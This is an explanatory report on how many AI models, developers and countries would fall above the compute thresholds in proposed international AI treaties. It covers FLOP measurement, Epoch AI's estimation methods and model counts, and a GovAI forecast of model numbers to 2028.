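# How many AI models, developers and countries would fall above proposed treaty compute thresholds

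## Compute thresholds in proposed AI treaties

A compute threshold is a total amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model, above which a legal rule applies to the model or its developer. During training, a developer passes large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Researchers measure this computation, which is nearly all multiplication and addition, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and California have used compute thresholds in domestic rules. Several groups that fear a loss of human control over advanced AI have drafted treaties under which states would license, monitor or forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP. The practical effect of such a treaty would depend on how many models exceed its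 threshold, who makes them and in which countries.

### What training compute measures

FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP per second, often written FLOPS, measures how fast chips and data centres compute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, gives the example of sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the same chips would need some 20 years for 10^25 FLOP and 2,000 years for 10^27. Developers of the largest models reach such totals by running many thousands of chips at once. *Domestic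 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2×10^25, 10,000 times as much.

Drafters differ over which computation to count towards a model's total. Scher and colleagues count pre-training, the first long run on broad data, separately from post-training, the later runs that refine the model, and set a lower limit for post-training. They count either the operations as performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to less precise arithmetic. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) combines data preparation, training and fine-tuning in one figure. If another AI model generated some of the training data, its computation counts too, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to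 the input. The same model can therefore have different totals under the two methods, so two treaties with the same 10^25 threshold may cover different models. Outsiders usually have to estimate either figure because they seldom see a developer's records.

### Why regulators start from compute

Regulators would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training, so Scher and colleagues use compute as a substitute. Developers can estimate the FLOP of a large run in advance because they have to secure the chips for it. The companion note to the draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, adds that inspectors can check the figure from outside by monitoring chips, and that it correlates with how much money a developer has to spend.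 Belfield notes that organisations able to pay for very large runs can therefore also afford to deal with a regulator, while smaller developers stay below the threshold and avoid the burden.

Tests of finished models come late, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) object that they also look only for dangers somebody has already thought of. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposes an international mechanism to pause large training runs. It would keep a compute threshold as the trigger and use tests to recalibrate the threshold over time.

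Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability. Researchers have documented scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as the FLOP spent on pre-training rise. However, a lower prediction error does not translate directly into a particular skill, and the laws describe training with fixed algorithms and data, both of which change over time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute relies on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and it suspects that the recent pace is faster. At a threefold annual decline, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match the capability of a run of 9×10^24 FLOP today. Developers also gain capability from post-training and from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and these gains are harder to predict from FLOP.

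How much this looseness matters depends on what the threshold is for. If crossing it only triggers closer examination, the developer of a harmless model faces some paperwork and delay. A ban would stop the harmless model altogether, with no later examination to correct the mistake unless the treaty provides for exemptions.

### What crossing a line would trigger

The lightest consequence is that the developer must notify an authority about a run. Belfield, writing when the US government still required such reports, sketched how this duty might grow. Governments would first ask for advance notice, then for a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and in time they might require a regulator's approval before the run could start. Audits of data centres would guard against undeclared runs.

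Scher and colleagues propose that states report every training run above 10^22 FLOP to the coalition's technical body in advance, with an estimate of the total FLOP and access to the training code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues call this "monitoring", but it comes close to licensing.

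A policy brief from ControlAI, the campaign group that published *A Narrow Path*, describes a system of three licences. A developer would need the first, a training licence, for any run above 10^25 FLOP. To get it, the developer would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks.

The strictest draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but its technical body could allow exceptions for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing. The number of models above 10^24 FLOP is therefore an upper limit on how many the ban would stop, since some could be exempt.

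### The thresholds in four proposals

Four published proposals for international agreements include compute figures. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is a plan to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for 20 years. Aguirre's essay has a similar aim and distinguishes AI development that states should prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from development they should manage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the figures from all four proposals side by side, and the table below follows that list.

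| Proposal | Monitoring or licence above | Ban above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring and prior approval) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None listed | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
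| Keep the Future Human | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

The second row is the least firm. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite as the point where closer scrutiny would begin, while Koopmanschap and Barten list it as the threshold for a ban. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, which gives the entry some authority, but the number is better read as an illustration of where a pause might begin than as a settled treaty term.

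The hardware limits help enforce the limits on total compute. Inspectors can find a cluster of chips more easily than they can add up everything it has computed, so a treaty can cap unsupervised clusters at a size that would make an illegal run impractically long. Scher and colleagues chose their 16-chip limit because such a run would take two years of uninterrupted computing, a long time to go unnoticed. A cluster just under the licensing speed in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's licensing speed is ten times higher, and a cluster just under it would need less than four months. The two plans have the same FLOP totals, but Aguirre's leaves much more room for an unlicensed run.

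The thresholds for the proposed training bans span three orders of magnitude. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues placed near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. A new run of that size would be illegal under their treaty but would not need a licence under the two plans that require one from 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, at Belfield's figure of 2×10^25 FLOP, would need a licence under those two plans, and its developer could use 50 times as much compute before reaching their ban.

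Scher and colleagues deliberately set their threshold below the leading models. They argue that nobody knows how many FLOP would suffice for superintelligence, and that setting the threshold too high could be an irreversible mistake. They also expected any such treaty to take one or two years to come into effect, during which better algorithms would increase the capability gained from each FLOP. Arms control treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of capital ships.

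The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that its low threshold has drawbacks. A threshold set too low rules out a great deal of useful AI. It is also harder to enforce, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is far less conspicuous than one of 10^26 on 100,000. The higher thresholds in the other two plans ease both problems but leave a smaller safety margin if dangerous abilities turn out to need less compute than hoped.

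### Domestic precedents and the state of negotiations

Existing laws use compute thresholds of the same size. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies transparency duties to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Two US federal rules also used the 10^26 threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above it, but the Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. The other was the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind.

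These rules show that lawmakers will accept a compute threshold, but they are much weaker evidence that rival states could verify compliance with one. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that regulators in Europe and America have relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. A treaty between the United States and China would need more than self-reporting.

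As of October 2026, no agreement between states is publicly known to contain a compute threshold. In April, Ansari placed the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Some of the newer proposals do not use a FLOP threshold. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 AI Futures post by a group of AI forecasters, suggests that companies devote at least 70% of their computing capacity to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research. Another option in the post would bar companies from using any model less than nine months old for AI research. The group wrote for American regulators but considers broadly similar measures suitable for an international agreement. Such rules would still need a test of which companies they cover, and a threshold on training compute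 could serve as that test.

### Stock and flow

Measuring how much a threshold would cover requires counting both the models above it to date (the stock) and the models that newly cross it in a year (the flow).

Suppose that 40 models lie above a compute threshold on the day a treaty takes effect, and that developers add 15 in the first year and 25 in the second. These yearly additions are the flow, and the stock, or total above the threshold, rises from 40 to 55 to 80. Suppose also that a threshold ten times higher has 3 models above it on the first day and gains 6 in the first year and 14 in the second, so its stock rises from 3 to 9 to 23. A negotiator who looked only at the first-day stocks would miss that the higher threshold, with almost no models above it at the start, gains more than half as many models as the lower one in the second year.

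The flow and the stock matter for different clauses of a treaty. The flow determines how many notifications, licence applications or inspections arrive each year, and under a ban it indicates how many planned runs developers would have to abandon. The stock matters for the clauses on models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, so anyone could keep a copy, and Scher and colleagues concluded that a treaty could not stop people from using those models. They propose capping post-training at 10^23 FLOP because a treaty could still limit large modifications.

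Estimates can seem to conflict when one counts new models per year and another counts the cumulative total. Belfield expected in 2024 that international rules could focus on five to ten of the largest companies, each able to do a frontier training run only once or twice a year. That implies perhaps 5 to 20 new models a year, at a time when 10^26 FLOP was the usual threshold for a frontier run. The 50 to 100 models given by Scher and colleagues are a cumulative total, above a threshold 100 times lower.

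## How models above a threshold are counted

Counting either the stock or the flow requires a list of models and a compute figure for each. The main public source for the list and the figures is a database that Epoch AI, a research organisation, has compiled from scientific papers, company announcements and news reports. In 2026 it held 3,731 models but had training-compute figures for only 1,429 of them (38%), according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's fields.

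A count of models above a threshold therefore depends on how thoroughly somebody searched for models and how well they estimated each one's compute. It also depends on what they count as a separate model, because developers release many versions of the same model.

### Finding candidate models

To find models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked at recent releases from leading AI companies, the top models on benchmark leaderboards (rankings based on standard sets of test questions or tasks), and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing model files. It reviewed every recent release from seven companies it knew had enough chips to train such models: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers only briefly.

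Epoch AI used the leaderboards to find models from developers that nobody was watching. It flagged any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three early models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. On Chinese leaderboards it used a lower cutoff and looked at every model that outscored models just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B.

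Screening models by benchmark score becomes less reliable over time, because better algorithms let a model match GPT-4's 2023 scores with far less compute. A good score is therefore only a reason to examine a model more closely. The screen also misses very large training runs that produced mediocre models.

Lower thresholds need a much wider search. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, looked for every model above 10^23 FLOP. They checked all models on Hugging Face with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. They also ran web searches in 15 languages other than English and read the top 100 results for each keyword. The Chinese searches were among the most productive and found many models they hadn't known about. They confirmed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and found 86 more that might be above it but whose developers had disclosed too little to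 tell. By 2026 the total of confirmed and possible models had risen from 167 to 521, according to Epoch AI.

### Compute from parameters and data

If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, anyone can estimate the compute by multiplication. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the organisation fills in missing values, gives this formula:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

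The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training example. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each incoming number by a parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, or four more per parameter. For a language model, a training example is one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word.

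Meta trained Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6 × (7×10^10) × (2×10^12) = 8.4×10^23 FLOP.

Some newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The formula has to use the number of parameters active per token for these models, because the total number would overstate the compute.

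### Compute from hardware and training time

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed they achieved in practice. Meta reported 1,720,320 chip-hours, or 6.2×10^9 chip-seconds, for Llama 2-70B on Nvidia's A100, which can perform about 312 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit format. At full speed the chips would have performed 1.9×10^24 FLOP, and at 40% utilisation they performed 7.7×10^23.

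The two results for Llama 2-70B differ by about 9%, which is reassuring because they start from different facts. When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers to work from parameters and data, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% utilisation, which would put the hardware estimate for Llama 2-70B between 5.8×10^23 and 9.7×10^23 FLOP, a range of less than a factor of two.

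The estimate is much less certain when the chip count and training time are uncertain too. OpenAI has published neither for GPT-4, so Epoch AI relied on second-hand reports. Epoch AI grades its estimates by the margin of error it has 90% confidence in: a factor of 3 for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". It cites GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate. Taken literally, this grade means that GPT-4's training compute, estimated at 2.1×10^25 FLOP, is between 7×10^23 and 6.5×10^26 FLOP with 90% confidence.

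Developers have the records to calculate their own totals much more accurately. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how to apply the EU AI Act, describe the same two approaches for companies that must do this.

### Compute from benchmark scores

For many leading commercial models, outsiders know neither the size nor the hardware. In these cases Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores, a method it calls imputation. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which each curve matches the score of the model in question and takes the median across benchmarks.

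To account for improvements in algorithms, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not estimate the training compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating, because its scores would have led to an overestimate. It also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1. These models use extra compute to answer each question, so their scores do not depend on training compute in the usual way.

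Epoch AI tested the method by removing models whose compute was known, one at a time or in one case a whole family at once, and estimating their compute from the remaining models.

| Model removed | Known FLOP | Imputed FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
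| Llama 3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2×10^23 | 3.5×10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8×10^25 | 4.6×10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

The mean error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. A count of models above 10^25 FLOP depends more on the errors near that threshold than on the mean. The two models closest to it, Qwen2.5-72B and the middle Llama 3 model, both used less than 10^25 FLOP, but the method placed both above it. The method never placed a model below the threshold that was actually above it. Seven comparisons are too few to establish a bias, but they suggest that imputation is more likely to overcount models than undercount them.

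Because video generators have no standard benchmarks, Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. People rated the output of OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 above Movie Gen's, and both developers had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI inferred that both models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It found no image generators, audio models, biology models or game-playing systems above that threshold.

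### The 33 models of June 2025

By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. The latest models on the list, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3, date from that period, so it omits everything released since. Some entries are much more precise than others.

| Epoch AI's label | Models | Estimates (FLOP) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | 1.0×10^25 to 4.6×10^26 | Llama 3.1-405B, Grok-3 |
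| Low-precision | 14 | 1.0×10^25 to 6.4×10^25 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus |
| Speculative | 10 | 5.0×10^25 and 1.5×10^26 for two models, none for the other eight | Claude Opus 4, o1, Veo 3 |

For the eight models without a compute estimate, Epoch AI relied on indirect evidence. It included GPT-4.1, for instance, because the model outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more chips by then.

Epoch AI also named 22 models that it believed were under 10^25 FLOP but could not be sure about. Some had estimates whose margin of error crossed the threshold. Others had no estimate, but their high leaderboard rankings and their developers' wealth suggested they might be above the threshold.

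Three of the 33 models (Aramco Metabrain, Mistral Large and Pangu Ultra) have an estimate of 1.1×10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's compute by dividing the reported cost of training by a cloud company's rental price for chips. If that estimate is three times too high, the true figure is 3.7×10^24 and the model does not belong on the list; if it is three times too low, the true figure is 3.3×10^25. A model listed at 1.1×10^25 FLOP has about a 56% chance of really exceeding 10^25, assuming that errors in either direction are equally likely and 90% of them are smaller than a factor of three. Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8×10^25, would stay above the threshold even if its estimate were three times too high.

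Inflection AI's two models are even closer to the threshold. The company reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, so whether it is above the threshold depends on rounding. The company said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4×10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0×10^25, assuming that the better model had used at least as much compute as its predecessor.

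Of the 25 models with a compute estimate, nine are below 2×10^25 FLOP, and five of those nine estimates are labelled low-precision. If all five models were under the threshold, the list would shrink from 33 to 28. If all five belonged on it and so did the 22 doubtful models, it would grow to 55. Both outcomes are unlikely because the errors would all have to run in the same direction, but the June 2025 count is still uncertain.

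### What counts as one model

Developers usually tune a base model to follow instructions, reason at length or write code, and other companies tune it again. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only models that come from a new large training run and treats tuned versions as part of the original model. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. This rule avoids counting a potentially large number of variants that are difficult to track, though Epoch AI acknowledges that some variants may matter in their own right.

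Its list of 33 models does not follow the rule strictly. OpenAI's o1 and o3 have their own entries, although Epoch AI thinks they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which is also on the list. If both were versions of GPT-4o, a strict count would give 31.

The EU uses a different test, which depends on who modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. This test does not apply to the original developer, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Any changes that developer makes after the first large run count as part of the same model, however much compute they take.

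The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues regulates training runs, whether or not they produce a separate model. It defines a run to include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts. Each run is measured against its own limit, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty falls under the lower post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP.

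DeepSeek's models show how much counts differ under these rules. Training V3 took about 3×10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate R1's total at about 4×10^24, so developing R1 from V3 took roughly 10^24, allowing for rounding. Suppose two outside companies had also tuned V3, one with 5×10^22 FLOP to answer customers' questions and the other with 1.5×10^24 to improve its reasoning. The table applies each rule to a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

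| Rule | V3 and R1 | V3, R1 and the two outside versions |
|---|---|---|
| Count every version whose total compute exceeds 10^24 | 2 | 4 |
| Count base models only (Epoch AI) | 1 | 1 |
| Count a modification by an outsider if it takes over a third of the original compute (EU) | 1 | 2 |
| Count runs above a ban limit (Scher and colleagues) | 2 | 3, while the fourth needs prior approval |

The same four releases therefore count as one, two, three or four models, depending on the rule. The EU count is also less certain than it looks. If an outside company had carried out the step from V3 to R1, it would have used almost exactly a third of V3's compute, so whether R1 counted as a new model would have depended on the second digit of both compute estimates. An outsider may not know the original model's compute at all. In that case, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, another law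 firm's guide, the test becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for the rest. V3 is below the systemic-risk threshold, so an outsider without a figure for its compute would apply the lower test of 3.3×10^22 FLOP, and the small customer-service version would also count as a new model.

The count also depends on which compute is included in a model's total, and drafters disagree about this. Some would include the compute used in everyday use of the model, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. A model with 8×10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 4×10^24 of reinforcement learning would be under a 10^25 threshold if only pre-training counted and over it if both did. As developers put more compute into post-training such as reinforcement learning, the choice of rule will decide whether more models are above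 the threshold.

Some rules also exclude models by type. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a chess program, a weather model or a speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally not count as a general-purpose model, so the duties for general-purpose models would not apply. For now this changes the count only slightly, since 7 of the 81 confirmed models in the 2024 survey by Rahman and colleagues had no language or text in their training data.

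### What a public database leaves out

Public databases cannot include models that developers never announce, and Rahman and colleagues could not say how many such models exist. They also described commercial products, such as security software and company chatbots, whose makers do not say whether they trained a large model or rent one. Epoch AI thinks that the largest models at any time are probably public while many smaller ones are not. It aims to add prominent public models to its database within days, but less prominent ones can take months, according to its entry rules, *Inclusion*. A count of the latest period will therefore be too low.

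The compute used for other well-known models is unknown. Epoch AI's database contains 70 notable base models from 2023 but has compute figures for only 44 of them. A count limited to those 44 would miss more than a third of that year's notable base models.

The word "notable" removes more. A model qualifies if it meets any one of several conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations in the scientific literature;
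- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance to date on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical importance, or selection by Epoch AI's staff.

The citation bar is not consistent across the organisation's own pages, and Epoch AI's overview of the database still puts it at 1,000.

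The cost condition explains why the database covers frontier models well and smaller models less completely. Rahman and colleagues estimated that a run of 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. A run of 10^24 FLOP would then have cost several million dollars, enough to qualify automatically while the cutoff was $1 million. Once the most expensive model costs several hundred million dollars, the 1% rule raises the cutoff to several million, and a typical model of 10^24 FLOP no longer qualifies on cost alone. It then needs enough citations or users, or a record score, and an ordinary model from a smaller company may have none of these.

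### The undercount at 10^24 FLOP

In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and 84 of the notable models had a compute estimate. Counting only those 84 would give about a quarter of the known total, which itself excludes any models Epoch had not found.

At 10^25 FLOP the gap was much smaller, since 25 of the 33 known models had a figure. The multiplier there was 1.3.

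The ban threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues, 10^24 FLOP, falls between the two. The largest run known in mid-2025, Grok-3, used 4.6×10^26 FLOP, 460 times that threshold. Epoch AI warns that its projections may be too low by a factor of four or more at two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier, but its evidence for the factor of four comes from 10^23 FLOP, which was closer to four orders below Grok-3. A multiplier of two to three, roughly midway between 1.3 and 3.9, is a reasonable guess for 10^24. The real number of models above 10^24 FLOP is therefore probably at least twice the number of notable models in Epoch AI's data.

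Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list are all above 10^24 if their compute estimates are roughly right, and most of the 22 doubtful ones probably are too. That makes about 50 before adding models that clearly belong between 10^24 and 10^25, such as DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2.5-72B, so the lower end of the range is too low. If the count grew by the same factor with each tenfold drop in the threshold, from 33 at 10^25 to 324 at 10^23, it would be just over 100 at 10^24. The top of the range is therefore the better starting figure for base models, and the figure would be higher for a treaty that counted tuned versions separately.

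The gap at 10^24 FLOP will also widen as the largest training runs grow, because the database's coverage is thinnest for models far below the frontier. Rahman and colleagues calculated in 2024 that if the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, models of 10^24 FLOP would have less than a thousandth of the training compute of the leading models by 2026.

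## The GovAI forecast to 2028

Forecasting how many models will exceed a threshold requires estimating how much compute developers will have and how they will divide it among models. Kumar and Manning made such a forecast for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025). It covers foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26.

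Kumar and Manning project the total compute available for AI, estimate how much of it developers will spend on training released models, and divide that amount among models of different sizes. They then draw individual models at random until they have used up the compute allotted to each size.

### How much compute goes to training

Kumar and Manning assume that total AI compute grows about 4.1 times a year. This is an average of two growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one: (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1. The weights matter because the growth compounds. From 2023 to 2028, compute would grow about 450-fold at the lower rate, 1,160-fold at the average and 9,900-fold at the higher rate.

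The 3.4 comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65, which together multiply the world's AI computing capacity by about 2.25 a year. He also expected the leading AI company's share of that capacity to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Multiplying 2.25 by 1.5 gives 3.4, so the figure is the growth in one leading company's compute. Kumar and Manning use it for AI compute as a whole, for which Dean's figure is 2.25.

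The next input is the fraction of AI compute that goes to training released models. Kumar and Manning set it at 40% at first and 30% later. The 40% matches Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. He reasoned that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100 chips for four months on one large pre-training run, and the same number for two and a half months on reinforcement learning. Dean called this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast".

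A later estimate from Epoch AI is much lower. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Dean's 40% covers all of OpenAI's training runs, whether or not they led to a release, so Epoch AI's figure is closer to what Kumar and Manning need.

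The error may have little effect, depending on where the projection starts. The recorded compute of models released in 2023 totals 1.35×10^26 FLOP. If a forecaster divides this by 40% to estimate all AI compute, then multiplies by 40% again for a later year, the percentage cancels out. Only the drop from 40% to 30% changes the result, cutting training compute in the later years by a quarter. With that cut, growth of 4.1 times a year takes the 2023 total to about 1.2×10^29 FLOP in 2028.

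### How the compute is divided among models

Developers spend most training compute on a few very large models and the rest on many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning describe the split with a rule that they fitted to models from 2017 to 2023:

share of training compute spent on models of size m or less = (m / M)^k

Here m is a model's training compute, M is the compute of the year's largest run, and k is a number between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models up to half the size of the largest run account for half of the year's training compute, and models up to a tenth of its size account for a tenth. A lower k shifts some compute towards smaller models. Models below a tenth of the largest run account for 13% of the compute if k is 0.9 and 8% if k is 1.1, so models within a factor of ten of the largest run account for between 87% and 92%.

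In 2023 the largest run used 5×10^25 FLOP. About 90% of that year's total of 1.35×10^26 FLOP, or 1.2×10^26, would go to models between 5×10^24 and 5×10^25 FLOP. Models between 5×10^23 and 5×10^24 FLOP would account for about 1.2×10^25.

The rule allocates compute to sizes of model, and Kumar and Manning convert this into a number of models by sampling models within each size band until they have used up the band's budget. For example, suppose the top order of magnitude in 2023 is a single band with a budget of 1.2×10^26 FLOP. One set of draws might use up the budget with five models of 5, 3, 2, 1.2 and 0.8×10^25 FLOP. Another might produce the same largest model and eight others of between 0.5 and 1.5×10^25 FLOP, for a total of nine. Repeating the draws many times gives a range of possible counts.

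### The largest model share

The result depends heavily on the largest model share, which is the fraction of the year's compute that the largest run uses. In 2023 this share was 5×10^25 / 1.35×10^26, or 37%.

When the largest run takes a small share of the compute budget, developers train many models, because none can be bigger than the largest. They need at least 20 models to use the whole budget if the largest run takes 5% of it, and at least two if it takes 50%. In practice there are more models than these minimums, since most are smaller than the largest.

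For a given total, though, a low share makes the largest run smaller. If developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in a year, the largest run uses 5×10^27 FLOP at a share of 50% and 5×10^26 FLOP at a share of 5%. Several models would exceed a threshold of 10^27 FLOP in the first case and none would in the second. A low share therefore raises the count at thresholds far below the largest run but can reduce it at thresholds close to the size of that run.

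### A formula for the yearly number of new models

The allocation rule gives a simple formula for the number of models that cross a threshold each year. The formula is an approximation that assumes k is exactly 1, and it is not part of Kumar and Manning's forecast.

Suppose that developers spend a total of T FLOP on training in a year and that the largest run uses M, so that the largest model share s is M/T. When k is 1, the rule spreads the compute evenly over model sizes from zero to M. A narrow range of sizes with width dm then receives T × dm/M, which equals dm/s. Each model in that range costs m FLOP, so the range contains dm/(s × m) models. Adding up all the ranges from the threshold t to the largest run M gives:

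new models above t in a year ≈ ln(M / t) / s

The natural logarithm, ln, appears because the same amount of compute can train many more small models than large ones. The formula applies only when M is larger than t, since otherwise no model crosses the threshold.

The projected training total for 2028 is about 1.2×10^29 FLOP. The largest model's share is set at 0.158, the geometric midpoint between 5% and 50%, which makes the largest run roughly 2×10^28 FLOP. That is 200 times a threshold of 10^26 (M/t = 200), and the natural logarithm of 200 is 5.3, so the formula gives 5.3 / 0.158, or about 34 new models. Kumar and Manning's median count above 10^26 also rises by 34 during 2028, from 47 to 81.

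In the same formula, varying k from 0.9 to 1.1 gives forecasts between 40 and 29, compared with the 34 above. The largest model's share of training compute has a much bigger effect. The next table shows this for a fixed training total of 1.27×10^29 FLOP, which corresponds to a largest run of 2×10^28 FLOP and a share of 0.158.

| Largest model share | Largest run in 2028 (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | New models above 10^27 | New models above 10^28 |
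|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3×10^27 | 83 | 37 | 0 |
| 15.8% | 2.0×10^28 | 34 | 19 | 4 |
| 37% (as in 2023) | 4.7×10^28 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 50% | 6.3×10^28 | 13 | 8 | 4 |

A share of 5% puts more than six times as many models above 10^26 FLOP as a share of 50%. If the share stayed at its 2023 level, about half as many models would cross 10^26 FLOP in 2028 as in the median forecast.

### Results for fixed thresholds

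Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the end of 2028 count every model released up to that date.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Median number of models | 90% interval | Top of the interval divided by the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 | 103 to 306 | 3.0 |
| 10^26 | 81 | 45 to 148 | 3.3 |
| 10^27 | 27 | 9 to 56 | 6.2 |

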